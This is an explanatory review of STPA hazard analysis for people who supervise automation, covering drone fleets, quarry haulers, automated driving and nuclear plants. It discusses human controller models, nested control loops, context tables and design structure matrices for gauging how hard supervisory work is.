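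The counts are a weak measure of safety. The scenario in which a plan becomes outdated after approval has five branches, and counting them separately would raise the total without adding any new information. The 130 scenarios also have no assigned probabilities, so a designer can't tell from the total which ones to spend the most money on.

More importantly, the study analysed an abstract design and tested no operators. It shows that a late approval could happen for these reasons, but not how often it would happen or whether the recommended alert would make it rarer. Johnson and colleagues regard the abstraction as a strength because the results apply to many designs. They also point out that simulations reveal only what they are designed to test and tend to assume reliable automation. That is a good reason not to begin with a simulator, but finding out how fast people can read still requires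 testing them. A team could give a few operators a planner, vary how often it revises its plans, and see when the operators stop reviewing the plans properly.

### Why the unsafe command made sense at the time

In 2017, a nurse at a Tennessee hospital gave a patient vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, instead of the sedative Versed, and the patient died. "The nurse gives the wrong drug" is a valid unsafe control action, but it does not explain why the error happened. Harrington notes that the unit was severely understaffed and that the nurse was a "floater", who worked wherever the hospital needed help and had less experience of radiology work than a specialist. Prosecutors charged the nurse, while the managers who had arranged the work did not face the same scrutiny.

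STPA encourages analysts to look for conditions like these but gives little guidance on people. The 2018 handbook notes that training, procedures and past experience shape a person's decisions, but says little about how to investigate these influences. Several MIT theses have tried to provide more guidance.

Thornberry's *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2014) added two categories of cause for human controllers, bringing the total to five. The first is flawed detection and interpretation of feedback. The second is "inappropriate affordance of action". The term "affordance" comes from ecological psychology and means something that a person's surroundings allow or invite them to do. An "approve" button that stays bright after a plan has expired would be an inappropriate affordance. Thornberry revisited an existing STPA of In-Trail Procedure,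 a proposed aircraft manoeuvre, and found additional causes and new instances of unsafe control actions.

France's 2017 thesis, *Engineering for humans*, proposed a simpler model that human factors specialists and other engineers could discuss together. The model aims to explain why unsafe behaviour can seem appropriate to the person at the time. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) summarises it as three questions: how did the operator choose the action, what did the operator know or believe about the system, and how did the operator come to believe it? These beliefs include both the automation's state and how it behaves.

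Suppose the drone operator approves too late because she doesn't know that a plan has become urgent.

The supervisor may have been working through the proposals in the order they arrived, or she may have put this one off to look at a drone that seemed to be in trouble. Either choice would be sensible if the plan could wait.

The supervisor believed that the plan could wait. She may also have believed that the fleet controller would warn her if this changed, or that it would replace an expired plan without her help.

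The supervisor's belief that the plan could wait was true when the plan arrived, and nothing on the screen corrected it later. She might trust that a warning would come because of her training, because an earlier system gave warnings, or because for months no plan happened to expire while she was busy.

The recommended alert would correct her belief about the deadline. It might do nothing for an operator who thinks that the software replaces expired plans, because she could see the alert and leave the matter to the fleet controller. The designers would have to show that operator what happens when the deadline passes, or cover it in training. An operator may also miss the alert while dealing with another drone or mistake it for a routine message, as Thornberry's categories suggest.

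Harrington goes further and gives analysts a long set of ready-made prompts, meant for those without much training in human factors, that cover managers and regulators as well as operators. Harrington's model also replaces a machine's "current state" with a person's current goal, because people respond to the same information differently depending on what they are trying to achieve. An operator who wants to finish the survey by noon will treat a doubtful plan differently from one whose supervisor has just complained about a near miss.

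One prompt that fits the drone system particularly well is that a controller may think two pieces of information come from separate sources when both depend on the same one. The survey operator's screen and the planning software used the same old position for drone 2, so their agreement was no evidence that the position was current.

The evidence for these extensions consists mainly of worked examples. France compared four versions of an automated parking system, at different levels of automation, to see how each would affect the driver's behaviour. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, applied the model to the pilots' control of pitch, the angle of the nose, in the stall that ended Air France flight 447 in 2009. This is a weaker test than predicting a mistake nobody has made yet, because investigators had already established what happened. Leveson supervised the theses by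 Thornberry, France, Johnson and Harrington, so Stoll's work at the University of Stuttgart and the German Aerospace Center is a useful outside test.

Stoll used the model on the safety pilot of a solar-powered aircraft meant to stay in the stratosphere for at least 90 days. Stoll made a single list of everything the pilot might believe about the aircraft, then went back to it for each unsafe control action and asked which false beliefs could lead to that action. The amount of work grows quickly, as the unsafe control actions for the start of the flight alone fill thirteen tables in the appendix. The detailed scenarios cover only the first six entries.

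An analyst can also produce a believable explanation of the drone operator's thinking without ever meeting a drone operator. Answering the three questions doesn't show whether the explanation is true, and two analysts could easily produce different ones. Before redesigning the screen, it would make sense to ask a few operators what they think happens to a plan when its deadline passes.

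## Grouping controllers by the level of decision they make

A drone's autopilot and the operator above it can both issue unsafe commands, but the autopilot constantly makes small corrections, while the operator makes occasional judgements with incomplete information. Sorting controllers by how hard their jobs are could help a team decide which jobs to automate and what to show people. STPA has no scale for difficulty. A controller's height in the control structure shows its authority, and Leveson and Thomas group components only to keep the drawing readable. An analyst who wants to group controllers by difficulty therefore has to borrow a scheme from elsewhere.

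A controller's authority is a poor guide to how difficult its decisions are. In the quarry that Baumgart and Punnekkat describe, Fleet Control sits above the remote operator because it can refuse to give him control of a hauler. Fleet Control mainly has to check who controls the hauler now, while the operator has the harder task of driving it past people and other machines.

The word "level" causes confusion because researchers also use it for things other than the kind of decision a controller makes. In *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, a "Level 1" control structure shows the main components and a "Level 2" structure breaks them into parts, so the levels differ only in detail. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) looks at how controllers work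 together, and contrasts a human who supervises an automated controller with teams whose members coordinate and change roles. Autonomy scales use levels too, but they don't measure difficulty. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) reviewed scales for cars, aircraft, surgical robots, factories and spacecraft, found none that made complexity explicit, and left it out of its own scale as a matter for future work.

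There doesn't appear to be any published method for grouping the controllers in an STPA structure by control complexity. The closest is a 2023 proposal for automated driving, which sorts controllers by the level of decision they make. Most of the available schemes are based on level of decision, though it is only a rough stand-in for difficulty. A controller with a simple job can still be hard to get right if it is connected to many others or has to tell many situations apart, which the next section covers.

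### Nested loops for drones

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes the control of a drone as three nested loops. It doesn't give cycle times, so the speeds below are rough figures for a small survey drone.

| Loop | What belongs in it | Speed | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion control (inner) | Keeping the aircraft stable | Many corrections a second | Gusts and how the aircraft responds |
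| Navigation (middle) | Reaching waypoints on time, staying out of no-fly zones | Seconds to minutes | Weather and other traffic |
| Mission management (outer) | Watching the sensors and deciding what to do next | Minutes to hours | What the information means, and whether the plan still serves its purpose |

Another loop, for monitoring the aircraft's health, runs alongside all of these. Cummings and colleagues draw it as a dashed line because a person attends to it only when nothing else is more urgent.

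The outer loops depend on the inner ones. A drone that can't stay level can't follow a route, and a drone that can't follow a route can't survey a field. The inner loops depend much less on the outer ones, because the drone can circle while an operator takes ten minutes to choose the next field. A person who handles all three loops should therefore attend to motion first, which leaves little attention for the other two. Cummings and colleagues attribute many crashes of the Predator, a military drone, to operators who got these priorities wrong.

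A National Academies report on drones divides the control of a fleet in nearly the same way and also describes where each layer runs. Flight control and vehicle management typically run on board each aircraft, while some or all of mission management runs elsewhere and covers the whole fleet. An STPA analyst can use this to see which control loops will stop working if the radio link fails.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

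Cummings and colleagues associate the motion loop with skill and the mission loop with knowledge. They take these terms from Rasmussen. His *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguishes three ways people control things. Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention, as in riding a bicycle, and people usually can't explain how they do it. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure, such as a recipe, which the person can report. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no stored rule fits. The person then has to work out the goal, think of possible plans and test them, in practice or in their head.

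People also use the same information differently at each level. A pilot flying a drone by hand follows the altitude reading continuously, as a signal. An operator with a rule such as "if it drops below 30 metres, order a climb" treats the reading as a sign that triggers the rule. If the altitude keeps falling after the climb order, she needs to work out what the reading means about the drone's condition, and it becomes what Rasmussen calls a symbol.

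It is hard for operators to notice when no rule covers their situation. Rasmussen's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which no procedure had been written. One operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge using the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. Another said the crew were still trying to decide which procedure to follow.

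Rasmussen's levels describe behaviour, so a controller in the diagram may not fit a single level. The boundary between skill and rule shifts with training and attention, and the levels operate together. An operator who has approved two hundred routine surveys is probably following a rule, even though she is working in the mission loop. A pilot working in the motion loop has to reason when his drone suddenly turns left after being told to turn right. The loops therefore seem better for sorting controllers in the second step of STPA, and Rasmussen's levels seem better for explaining, in the fourth step, why a person gave an unsafe command.

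### Strategic, tactical and operational control

The 2023 driving proposal comes from engineers at the Chinese carmaker FAW and the consultancy OMNEX. Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, studied a highway pilot at SAE Level 3, which means that the car drives itself in limited conditions and a user must be ready to take over. (SOTIF is an industry standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has malfunctioned.) They build the control structure from layers that SAE, the engineering body, uses to describe driving:

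- The strategic controller decides where the car is going, whether to start at all, and whether to break off the trip and bring the car to a low-risk state.
- The tactical controller plans manoeuvres in response to the road and other traffic, and produces a path for the car to follow.
- The operational controller steers, accelerates and brakes to stay close to that path.

Yang and colleagues give no loop times and describe all the layers as continuous processes. Most of the uncertainty is in the tactical layer, which has to deal with other road users, and they consider this layer the most critical for safety. The operational controller never has to determine whether the path is safe, so its list of loss scenarios is short. Yang and colleagues hope this will help avoid having to test a car over billions of miles.

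The division makes each controller's job easier to analyse, but it could hide a problem between them. Suppose the tactical controller plans a lane change into a gap, and the gap closes before the car moves. The operational controller then accurately follows a path that was safe when the tactical controller chose it but no longer is. This is the same problem as the stale approval in the drone study, but between two pieces of software. It is harmless if the tactical controller replans fast enough, which we can't judge without the missing loop times.

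The published results are preliminary and don't make much use of the layers. The team found 13 hazards and 24 control flows, but counted flows only for the strategic and operational controllers, leaving out the controller they consider most critical. All ten of the unsafe control actions they list concern steering or speed, and none is a bad decision about where to go or whether to start. SAE's layers also overlap, since two of its six driving tasks, monitoring the surroundings and responding to events, are both tactical and operational.

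### The Joint Control Framework

The Joint Control Framework, which Jonas Lundberg and Björn Johansson published in 2020, has six levels. Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius, in *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (2021), applied it to a future system for managing delivery drones over a city. The examples in this table come mostly from their work:

| Level | What the controller decides | Example |
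|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | Two delivery services are getting in each other's way |
| 5. Effects | What to achieve | No conflicts between services over the delivery hubs |
| 4. Values | How much is enough, and which goal gives way | This many conflicts justifies stepping in |
| 3. Generic | Which reusable plan to use | A zone that only one service may enter |
| 2. Implementation | How to carry it out here | Place the zone over this hub |
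| 1. Physical | What is where, and how to act on it | Steer a drone around an obstacle |

The framework sorts what controllers perceive, decide and do, rather than sorting the controllers directly. It plots each item on a chart that looks like sheet music, with a line for each level and time running from left to right. Lundberg and colleagues plotted one episode in which an air traffic controller checks two delivery services before they start flying. She notices after 16 seconds that their routes cross, runs a simulation, and sees the conflicts at 1 minute 8 seconds. She then closes the airspace over each hub to the other service, finds that conflicts remain between the hubs, and moves one service to a different altitude. After 3 minutes 23 seconds she decides the problem is solved.

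The ten decisions in the published log are all at levels 4 to 6, and the fifteen perceptions and six actions are all at levels 2 and 3. So the controller makes high-level decisions about what matters while looking at simulated traffic and moving zones. If a designer classed her as a high-level controller and removed the detailed traffic picture, she would lose the information she bases her decisions on.

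The log also suggests that high-level decisions need not be slow. The framework assigns no speed to its levels, and in about three minutes this controller makes five decisions about what kind of situation she is in. But the researchers played the episode themselves in a simulator and chose the levels by judgement, so the timings illustrate how such work could go and are weak evidence of how fast real controllers are.

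### Sorting the quarry in two ways

The quarry is a good test of whether the choice of grouping scheme matters. The table sorts four jobs by the driving layers and by the Joint Control Framework, assuming the designers have given the site operator the stop button she lacked.

| Job | Driving layers | Joint Control Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Control sends a hauler on a mission | Strategic | Levels 3 and 2: it picks a standard mission and puts it into effect |
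| Fleet Control decides whether the remote operator gets HX 01 | No obvious place | Level 2: it allocates a machine |
| The remote operator drives HX 01 to repair | Tactical and operational | Levels 3 to 1: he plans manoeuvres and steers |
| The site operator stops a hauler near workers | Tactical and operational | She decides at levels 6 and 4 and acts at level 2 |

The schemes differ most in where they place Fleet Control. It is at the top of the driving scheme because choosing the destination is the highest-level decision in that scheme. It is only about halfway up the Joint Control Framework, where the higher levels include deciding what the haulers are for and how much delay is acceptable for safety. No controller in the published quarry structure makes those decisions. The site manager probably does, which is another reason to include the manager in the structure.

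They also classify the site operator differently. The driving layers group her with the remote operator because both respond to events on the road. But the remote operator watches one machine continuously, while the site operator has to decide within seconds whether people standing near a hauler are in danger or are mechanics who have already shut it down. She can't tell which from dots on a map. The Joint Control Framework makes this difference easier to see, so it is probably the better choice for designing her screen, while the driving layers are better for dividing up the hauler's software.

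Grouping controllers by decision level leaves more room for disagreement. One analyst might put "is this dangerous?" at level 6 and another at level 4. A single person can also belong to several groups at once, as the remote operator does. It would be sensible to sort individual jobs, as in the table, and to treat a controller as facing the time pressure of the fastest loop it has to close.

### Automating the inner loops

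In the quarry, software chooses the missions and a person sometimes does the driving. Designers usually aim for the opposite, automating the fast inner loops and leaving the outer ones to people. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, describes a current version of the usual arrangement for teams of aircraft. People set the mission's intent and limits, authorize actions and handle exceptions, while the aircraft manage time-critical coordination and motion.

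Speed is one reason to group controllers this way. Rasmussen cites an experiment by Pew in which people tracked a signal that moved back and forth. When the signal reached somewhere between half a cycle and one cycle per second, they stopped correcting errors and began generating the pattern themselves. Gusts of wind have no pattern to learn, so a person can't steady a small drone as quickly as its autopilot can.

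Another reason is that inner loops can keep working without outer ones. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) proposes putting an autonomy loop around every control loop in a spacecraft instead of relying on one central controller. It compares this to reflexes, which the spinal cord handles without waiting for the brain, although the brain can influence them. For example, a controller that detects a drop in current from the solar panels can turn them back towards the sun without outside instruction, and a higher loop can still give it a different goal. GURU describes trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, some of them with communications and GPS unavailable.

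Cummings and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies, covering nine experimental conditions, on how many vehicles one person could handle. All seven studies automated the motion loop. Operators managed one drone with no help on navigation or the mission, two with help on one of these, and four or five when software assisted with both, mostly by suggesting plans for them to approve. The numbers rose to eight and twelve when software did all the navigation.

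That trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The experiments were simulations, and Cummings and colleagues had to estimate afterwards how automated each one was. The counts of eight and twelve were for expendable weapons, including cruise missiles, which fly fast and don't come back. That leaves little time or fuel for a person to intervene after launch, so one person can be in charge of many of them.

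The inference also assumes that outer loops are slow, which isn't always true. During the Iraq war, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The decision to fire belongs to the outermost loop, but the software made it and gave the operators about 15 seconds to veto. Their displays were confusing and often wrong. Leaving people in the outer loop did little good because the loop ran at the speed of the software.

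It is also no longer obvious that a person has to control the outer loop. In 2007 Cummings and colleagues wrote that the judgement it requires was generally beyond automation. AI systems have since become much better at planning, and Yang and colleagues give the car the final decision on strategy. The user can ask for a destination, but the car decides whether it can get there safely. People may still want to decide what a mission is for, but a scheme of nested loops can't settle who should make that choice.

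### When an inner loop fails

The main objection to the usual design is that when an inner loop fails, the supervisor has to drop down a level at short notice. She switches from choosing which field to survey next to flying one drone, while the others continue without her. According to *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising drone fleets through a mixed-reality display, changes of control are among the most demanding events in supervisory work. A supervisor who has been only lightly involved may be slow to step in or may misjudge which mode the machine is in.

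*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes how long stretches of routine monitoring make people disengage before a rare hazard suddenly demands a great deal from them. Automating the inner loops successfully can make supervision harder, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that more autonomy can leave less time to intervene and give each person more to supervise.

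An operator may not have time to take over when a controller fails. If a survey drone 60 metres up loses its altitude control and sinks at 5 metres per second, it will hit the ground in 12 seconds. An operator who takes 4 seconds to notice, 6 to work out which drone it is and what is wrong, and 3 to take manual control will be a second too late, however well she flies.

Nylin, Lundberg and Westberg point out in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* that someone who takes over from automation has to understand both the situation and what the automation was doing about it, which may take longer than handling the problem without automation from the start. They propose that the person stay at the same level of decision-making. When the software reaches its limits, it should request help in terms that fit the work the person is already doing.

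They illustrate this with two aircraft on crossing paths in a future air traffic system. The software's most efficient solution is to turn one aircraft right, but that would take the aircraft 1.7 nautical miles closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow. A left turn is within the rules but makes the flight longer. If the software asked "left or right?", the controller would have to study the traffic to answer. Instead, it tells her that the best solution needs an exception to the border rule and that it has detected no conflicting traffic next door, then asks whether that is acceptable. She can then decide whether to call the neighbouring controller. The software also picks a moment when she isn't too busy. If she doesn't reply in time, it turns the aircraft left, and the only drawback is the longer flight.

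This is a good way to handle a trade-off, but Nylin and colleagues intend it only for non-critical situations and leave emergencies to alarms and backup systems. They have worked it out for one scripted scenario, and no operators have tried it. Asking at a high level also has a drawback. The operator who approved drone 3's detour was asked whether a route around the storm was acceptable, which was about the right level of question. The proposal was dangerous because of a lower-level detail, that drone 2's position was forty seconds old. An operator who gets only high-level questions has to trust the software about all such details. As a compromise, Vicente and Rasmussen suggest in *Ecological Interface Design* (1992) that an interface should support skill, rules and knowledge without forcing people to think harder than the task requires. For drone 3, that could mean showing the age of drone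 2's position next to the question.

In an emergency, it helps more if the machine can do something safe by itself. Even at the lowest level of Baker and Phillips's scale, a spacecraft switches itself to a safe mode when it detects an anomaly, and people on the ground then work out what happened. A quarry hauler can usually stop, but a drone has fewer choices because hovering or landing requires control loops that may have failed. The objection is therefore much more serious for aircraft than for trucks.

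For each inner loop in the control structure, an analyst can assume that the loop has failed and ask which controller takes over, and with what command and feedback. In the drone study by Johnson and colleagues, the operator can't command an individual drone directly, so she can't take over if one drone's flight controller malfunctions. The designers could give her a direct command and regular practice in using it, or they could give the drone an independent backup and stop relying on her to take over.

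## Grouping components by coupling and number of situations

Sorting controllers by their level of decision misses part of what makes a job hard. An operator who approves drone routes makes the same kind of decision whether she has two things to check or ten. One way to capture more of the difficulty is to count the situations a controller has to tell apart, a method from a formal extension of STPA. Another, from product design, is to measure coupling, which is how strongly the parts of the system depend on each other.

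### Counting situations

*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), an MIT doctoral thesis, formally defines the context of an unsafe control action. A context assigns one value to every variable that matters to the hazards, such as "the train is stopped" and "there is no emergency". The analyst lists the variables and their possible values, and writes each combination as a row of a context table. For each row, the analyst decides whether it would be hazardous to give the command, give it too early or too late, or withhold it.

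If the variables can take v₁, v₂, … vₙ values, the number of contexts for each command is

v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ.

Suppose that the safety of a detour for a survey drone depends on three things:

- whether another drone is near the route (yes or no)
- the battery (plenty, enough only to fly home, too little to get home)
- the weather on the route (clear, getting worse, stormy, unknown)

That makes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 contexts. If the operator can approve the detour, reject it or abort the flight, the analyst has 3 × 24 = 72 rows to judge. Adding the age of the other drone's last reported position, which can be fresh, old or missing, triples the contexts to 72 and the rows to 216. A fourth command or a fourth value for the new variable would each add 72 rows, while another variable would at least double the table.

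Context tables are optional. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes a software tool called PASTA that supports them but also lets analysts write contexts out in words.

### Shrinking the table

Thomas suggests several ways to keep the tables manageable, using the doors of a train as an example.

The analyst can merge columns. For example, fire, smoke and toxic gas can share a single "emergency" column, because the door controller's action depends only on whether passengers have to get out.

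Coarser values also reduce the number of situations. A train's speed can take infinitely many values, but only "stopped" and "moving" matter for the doors. The values still have to cover every possibility, including ones that are easy to overlook, such as a door being partly open rather than fully open or closed.

Analysts can also merge rows. With four two-valued variables, there are 16 contexts in which the controller might fail to open the doors. If the train is moving, keeping the doors closed is always safe, so one row replaces eight. If the train has stopped and there is an emergency, keeping them closed is hazardous wherever the train is, so one row replaces four. The other four contexts keep their own rows, which leaves six rows in total. Likewise, a human operator who knows that the train is moving doesn't need to check the other variables.

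For larger tables, the analyst can write rules and let software apply them. Thomas reports that a few simple rules were enough to fill tables with hundreds of rows. The software can also flag rows where two rules conflict or no rule applies.

*A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) goes further by applying a technique from software testing. The analyst keeps only enough rows to include every combination of values for any t variables. With t = 2, the 72 contexts for approving a detour shrink to 12. These 12 rows can miss hazards that need three conditions at once. For example, an approval might be dangerous only when another drone is nearby, its reported position is out of date and the battery is too low to wait for an update.

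### When no choice is safe

Many contexts can mean hard judgements, but the total number of rows is a crude guide. Thomas's nuclear example shows why. An operator can close a valve on the pipe that carries steam from the steam generator to the turbine. Closing it contains a leak, but it also removes one way of cooling the reactor. The relevant variables are whether a tube in the steam generator has ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe is leaking, whether the main steam line is leaking, and whether the other cooling systems are adequate. Each has two values, which gives 16 contexts. They fall into three groups:

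| Situation | Contexts | Closing the valve | Leaving it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rupture or leak | 2 | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Rupture or leak, other cooling adequate | 7 | Not hazardous if timed well | Hazardous |
| Rupture or leak, other cooling inadequate | 7 | Hazardous | Hazardous |

The right choice is clear in nine contexts, and in seven of them the operator should close the valve. Closing it too late is hazardous in all seven. Closing it too early is also hazardous in the four that involve a ruptured tube, because the pressure in the steam generator should come down first.

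In the other seven contexts, both choices lead to a hazard. Thomas suggests that if a tube has ruptured and cooling is inadequate, it may be best to leave the valve open and accept some radioactive steam in the rest of the system, but leaves the decision to nuclear experts. Without guidance, an operator would have to make that trade-off under pressure. The number of contexts with no safe choice therefore seems a better sign of how hard the operator's job is than the total number of contexts. It is also more useful to designers, who can look for ways to remove the conflict, such as adding backup cooling.

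Each column is something the supervisor needs to find out, because a controller can't avoid a hazardous context without knowing that it is in one. Some are hard to determine, such as a ruptured tube, which the operator can't see directly and has to infer from signs such as a high water level or radioactivity in the steam generator.

### How the analyst's choices affect the count

The number of situations depends on how finely the analyst describes the job. Thomas also describes the train doors at the level of individual sensors, with two columns for obstructions, three for speed, two for the platform, and one each for fire, smoke and gas. With two values for each of these ten columns, the table has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows instead of 16, although the doors and the decision are the same. Comparing two supervisors' counts is therefore meaningful only if the analyst has described both jobs in equal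 detail.

A small count can also mean that the analyst forgot a variable. Without the column for the age of a drone's position, the detour table has 24 rows for each command, and none of them describes an operator who approved a detour because the screen showed an old position. *FSTPA-I*, another formal version of this part of STPA, also relies on the engineer to specify the variables and their values. Software can generate every combination of the listed variables, but it can't identify the missing ones.

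It is even possible to count unsafe control actions without counting contexts. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), which uses a language model to carry out the analysis, gives the formula

N = 4 × (A + C × A + S × C × A),

where S, C and A are the numbers of sensors, controllers and actuators, and 4 is the number of ways in which a command can be unsafe. With four sensors, two controllers and four actuators, N = 4 × (4 + 8 + 32) = 176. Adding a new kind of weather wouldn't change this number, but adding a sensor would. The formula also multiplies as if every sensor fed every controller and every controller drove every actuator, which is rarely true. How much this matters depends on which parts are actually connected.

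### The design structure matrix

Coupling also determines how fast the number of situations grows. Suppose each of four drones can be in any of 24 situations. If the drones never affect each other, the operator can deal with them one at a time and only needs to know how to handle the same 24 situations. If the state of any drone can change the right decision for any other, there are 24⁴ = 331,776 joint situations. Most real fleets are probably somewhere in between. Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues face the same growth when they generate supervisory control software, and use the dependencies between parts of the system to split one large supervisor into a tree of smaller ones.

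They find these dependencies with a design structure matrix, which DSMweb's *Introduction to DSM* describes as a square matrix that shows how the elements of a system relate to each other. The rows and columns list the same elements, and a mark in a cell means that the two elements interact. Numbers can replace the marks to show how strongly the elements interact.

The following example matrix covers the software and equipment around a survey drone, with invented strengths of 3 or 9. The tracker reports where the drones are, and the image checker looks for gaps in the photographs.

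| | Planner | Camera | Tracker | Image checker | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Camera | | – | | 9 | |
| Tracker | 9 | | – | | 3 |
| Image checker | 3 | 9 | | – | |
| Autopilot | 9 | | 3 | | – |

Clustering means looking for groups of elements that interact a lot with each other and little with the rest. As DSMweb's *Different DSM types* explains, this only changes the order of the rows and columns and leaves the data alone:

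| | Planner | Tracker | Autopilot | Camera | Image checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | 9 | 9 | | 3 |
| Tracker | 9 | – | 3 | | |
| Autopilot | 9 | 3 | – | | |
| Camera | | | | – | 9 |
| Image checker | 3 | | | 9 | – |

The planner, tracker and autopilot form a flying group, and the camera and image checker form a picture group. A computer needs a rule for choosing between possible groupings. One rule multiplies each link's strength by the size of its group, or by the size of the whole system if the link runs between groups, then adds the results and picks the grouping with the lowest score. Putting all five components in one group scores 33 × 5 = 165. The two groups above score (9 + 9 + 3) × 3 + 9 × 2 + 3 × 5 = 96, the lowest of any grouping. Thebeau (2000), in *Knowledge Management of System Interfaces and Interactions for Product Development Processes*, also scored interactions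 to group the components of an elevator.

### Weighting links by complexity

The result depends on the strengths, and somebody has to choose them. Sellgren and Williamsson (2020), in *Architecting Complex Engineered Systems*, propose calculating the weight of each link as

W = ∛(novelty × performance × safety).

The engineer rates each factor 1, 3 or 9, where 9 means completely new or critical. Two components can be linked by their physical position or by a flow of information, energy or material, and a pair with several kinds of link gets the sum of their weights. For example, the signal from a vehicle's decision unit to its steering is critical for safety (9) and important for performance (3). If the technology is standard (1), the link's weight is ∛(9 × 3 × 1) = 3.

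The cube root keeps the weights between 1 and 9, but it also reduces the influence of safety. A link that is safety-critical but otherwise ordinary gets a weight of ∛9, or about 2.1, only about twice that of a completely ordinary link. A link that is critical only for performance gets the same weight. That may be reasonable for laying out a truck, but someone grouping controllers for a hazard analysis would probably want safety to count for more.

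Sellgren and Williamsson tried the weights on a concept for a self-driving electric truck that would carry goods between logistics hubs and weigh at most 44 tons with its trailer and load. They entered the links between 88 components in a matrix, including 97 flows of information. After 10,000 iterations, which took about two and a half hours on a laptop, the clustering algorithm produced 20 groups. The largest sensor group contained the lidars, radars, sonars, two of the four cameras and the unit that recognises objects. Motion planning was in another group with safety management and the steering controller. This grouping separates perception from decisions, somewhat like the nested loops used for drones.

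Replacing the weights with a 1 for every link produced 21 groups that mixed these functions. For example, the motor controllers were grouped with motion planning but not with the anti-lock brakes.

The weighted version looks more sensible, but that is mostly the judgement of the two people who proposed it. They didn't build the truck or compare the result with a layout by independent engineers. They also find some of the grouping questionable, since the algorithm separated the battery from its cooling and treated the six wheel suspensions inconsistently. Novelty could make little difference in the sample of links they publish, because they rate all of those links as standard, even the ones that connect components they rate as completely new.

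### Where the supervisor fits

The truck's 88 components don't include a person, but two of them connect it with people elsewhere. The unit that lets someone override the truck remotely is grouped with motion planning, while the unit that reports the truck's state is grouped with condition management. Sellgren and Williamsson don't discuss this separation. If separate teams developed the two groups, one would design the supervisor's command and the other her feedback, and both could easily fail to check whether the feedback arrives in time to inform the command.

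In the drone example, the only link between the groups runs from the image checker to the planner, because a drone has to refly any strip where the photographs have a gap. If no software connects them, the operator can easily read the report and ask for a new route. But if the company bought the tracker from another supplier and couldn't connect it to the planner or the autopilot, the operator would have to pass on positions that change every second. The supervisor has a lot to coordinate when there are many links between groups and software doesn't handle them. The matrix doesn't show whether software or the supervisor handles each link, so an analyst has to add that.

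Adding the supervisor to the matrix as a sixth component causes a different problem, because she is connected to everything and so doesn't belong in any one group. Clustering tools can set such elements aside as a "bus". Eclipse's *Design Structure Matrix (DSM) clustering* describes a method that does this to any element with more connections than the median multiplied by a factor between 1 and 4. If the supervisor is linked to all five drone components, she has five connections and the median is three, so a factor of 1.5 puts her on the bus and a factor of 2 doesn't. Changing the factor can make her look like a member of a group or like a link between groups.

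Scores for a whole structure can be misleading too. *Flexibility, Complexity, and Controllability in Large Scale Systems* (Broniatowski and Moses, 2014) measures how controllable a system is by dividing the number of paths from top to bottom by one plus the number of loops, on the reasoning that loops blur the lines of command. If an operator sends commands to four drones and hears nothing back, the system has four paths and no loops, so it scores 4. If each drone reports back, there are four loops and the score falls to 4/5. In STPA, the version without feedback is the dangerous one, so this measure isn't suitable for comparing supervision designs.

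### Whether the numbers predict difficulty

The closest test of such counts on people is a psychology experiment in Beckmann and Goode (2017), *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, which analysed data on 294 students. Each student controlled one of four simulated systems by changing its inputs to bring its outputs to target values. A system with 12 variables and 12 links was not significantly harder to control than one with 6 variables and 6 links, but a system with 6 variables and only 3 links was much easier. The best predictor of difficulty was the largest number of inputs that affected any single output, although one system that should have been harder by this measure turned out slightly easier.

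Beckmann and Goode argue that a task's complexity comes from the amount of information a person has to consider at the same time. For a supervisor, this suggests counting the variables that bear on one command instead of adding up the rows for all commands. But the students in their experiment controlled abstract systems with no automation to supervise, and the experiment measured their performance rather than their workload.

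There is also evidence that coupling slows people down. In *Collaboration and complexity*, Grogan and de Weck (2016) gave ten groups of three people 42 design tasks, in which they moved sliders until several outputs reached their targets. The time needed grew geometrically with the number of variables for highly coupled tasks, whereas an earlier experiment they describe found only linear growth for uncoupled tasks. When people shared a task and could see only their own sliders, collaboration took up about 50 to 60 percent of the time for pairs and 60 to 80 percent for groups of three. Although these tasks did not involve supervising machines, the results suggest that splitting a tightly coupled fleet between two operators might save less work than expected, because the operators would have to talk to each other.

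Air traffic control is closer to supervision. In the simulations reported in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, participants reported more workload when traffic was heavier and generally when the airspace was more complex, but workload did not differ significantly between medium and high complexity. This may be because the medium scenario had the same number of flights on fewer routes, which made some places more crowded. A measure based on the number of routes would not have captured this crowding.

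Researchers have had more success with the written emergency procedures of nuclear plants, where operators report higher workload on tasks with higher complexity scores. No one appears to have made a similar comparison for context tables or clustered control structures. A team could do so by giving operators decisions with different numbers of relevant variables and different links between drones, then comparing the counts with the operators' workload ratings and mistakes.

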